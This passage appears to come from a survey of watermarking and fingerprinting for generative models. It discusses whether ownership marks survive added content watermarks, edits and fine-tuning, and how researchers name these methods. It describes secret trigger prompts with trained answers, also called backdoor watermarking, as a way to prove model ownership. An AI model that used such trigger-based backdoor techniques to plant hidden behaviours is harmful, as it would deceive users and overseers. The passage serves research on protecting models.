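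The French mark's developers tested whether their ownership mark survived when an ordinary green-list content watermark was added during generation. They used three models with up to eight billion parameters. The French mark passed all five repeated checks on each model, as did two older methods based on secret prompts. Both results would be expected from how the marks work. A model that has memorised the answer to a secret prompt is nearly certain of each token, so the content watermark has almost no effect on the answer. Two green lists with independent keys overlap only by chance, so one adds noise to the other's count but no consistent bias. They measured only whether the ownership marks survived, not whether those marks weakened the content watermark.

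Interference can be worse in images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained generators to produce their DistSeal mark, then added a second content watermark from another scheme. The second mark lowered DistSeal's average bit accuracy by less than two percentage points with RAR-XL, which generates a picture piece by piece, and by about seven to eight points with a diffusion model. Most of the loss appeared only after editing. When DistSeal's mark was in the diffusion network, accuracy fell by about one point or less on unedited pictures, but from 83% to about 62% after a combination of edits.

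Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, found that separately trained video watermarks can coexist, as earlier researchers had found for images. They caution that the interference between these marks is uncontrolled because the marks weren't designed to coexist, and they train new marks to coexist with others.

An ownership mark can also conflict with protections that aren't watermarks. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) found conflicts between methods of proving ownership and two common kinds of training, one that makes a model resist adversarial examples and one that limits what it reveals about individuals in its training data. Training against adversarial examples is also a partial defence against false ownership claims, so a developer who adopts it for that reason may weaken their own mark.

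### Different names for the same marks

Researchers disagree about what to call these methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that one paper calls secret prompts with trained answers "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls them "backdoor watermarking". They reserve "fingerprinting" for methods that add nothing to the model, so they count secret prompts as watermarks. Xu, Yue and colleagues use "model fingerprinting" for any method that identifies a model, whether or not the owner has changed the model.

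Output watermarks embedded in a model's weights are harder to classify. Xu, Yue and colleagues class them as text watermarks because they are meant to trace content, but also consider them the only text watermarks that could reasonably serve to identify a model. *On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking in the Era of Gen-AI* (2024) classes marks that an owner reads from a model's ordinary outputs as a form of model copyright protection. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) treats tracing content and proving ownership as uses of the same technology.

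These differences matter when readers compare results. The French mark and OpenMark are both text watermarks that their developers trained into the weights, and both teams report how well their mark survives fine-tuning. The French mark survived every time, but OpenMark's detection rate fell to 37% after the longer of two fine-tuning runs. However, the French team pooled 1,000 answers from one suspect model, while the OpenMark team judged one 200-token text at a time.
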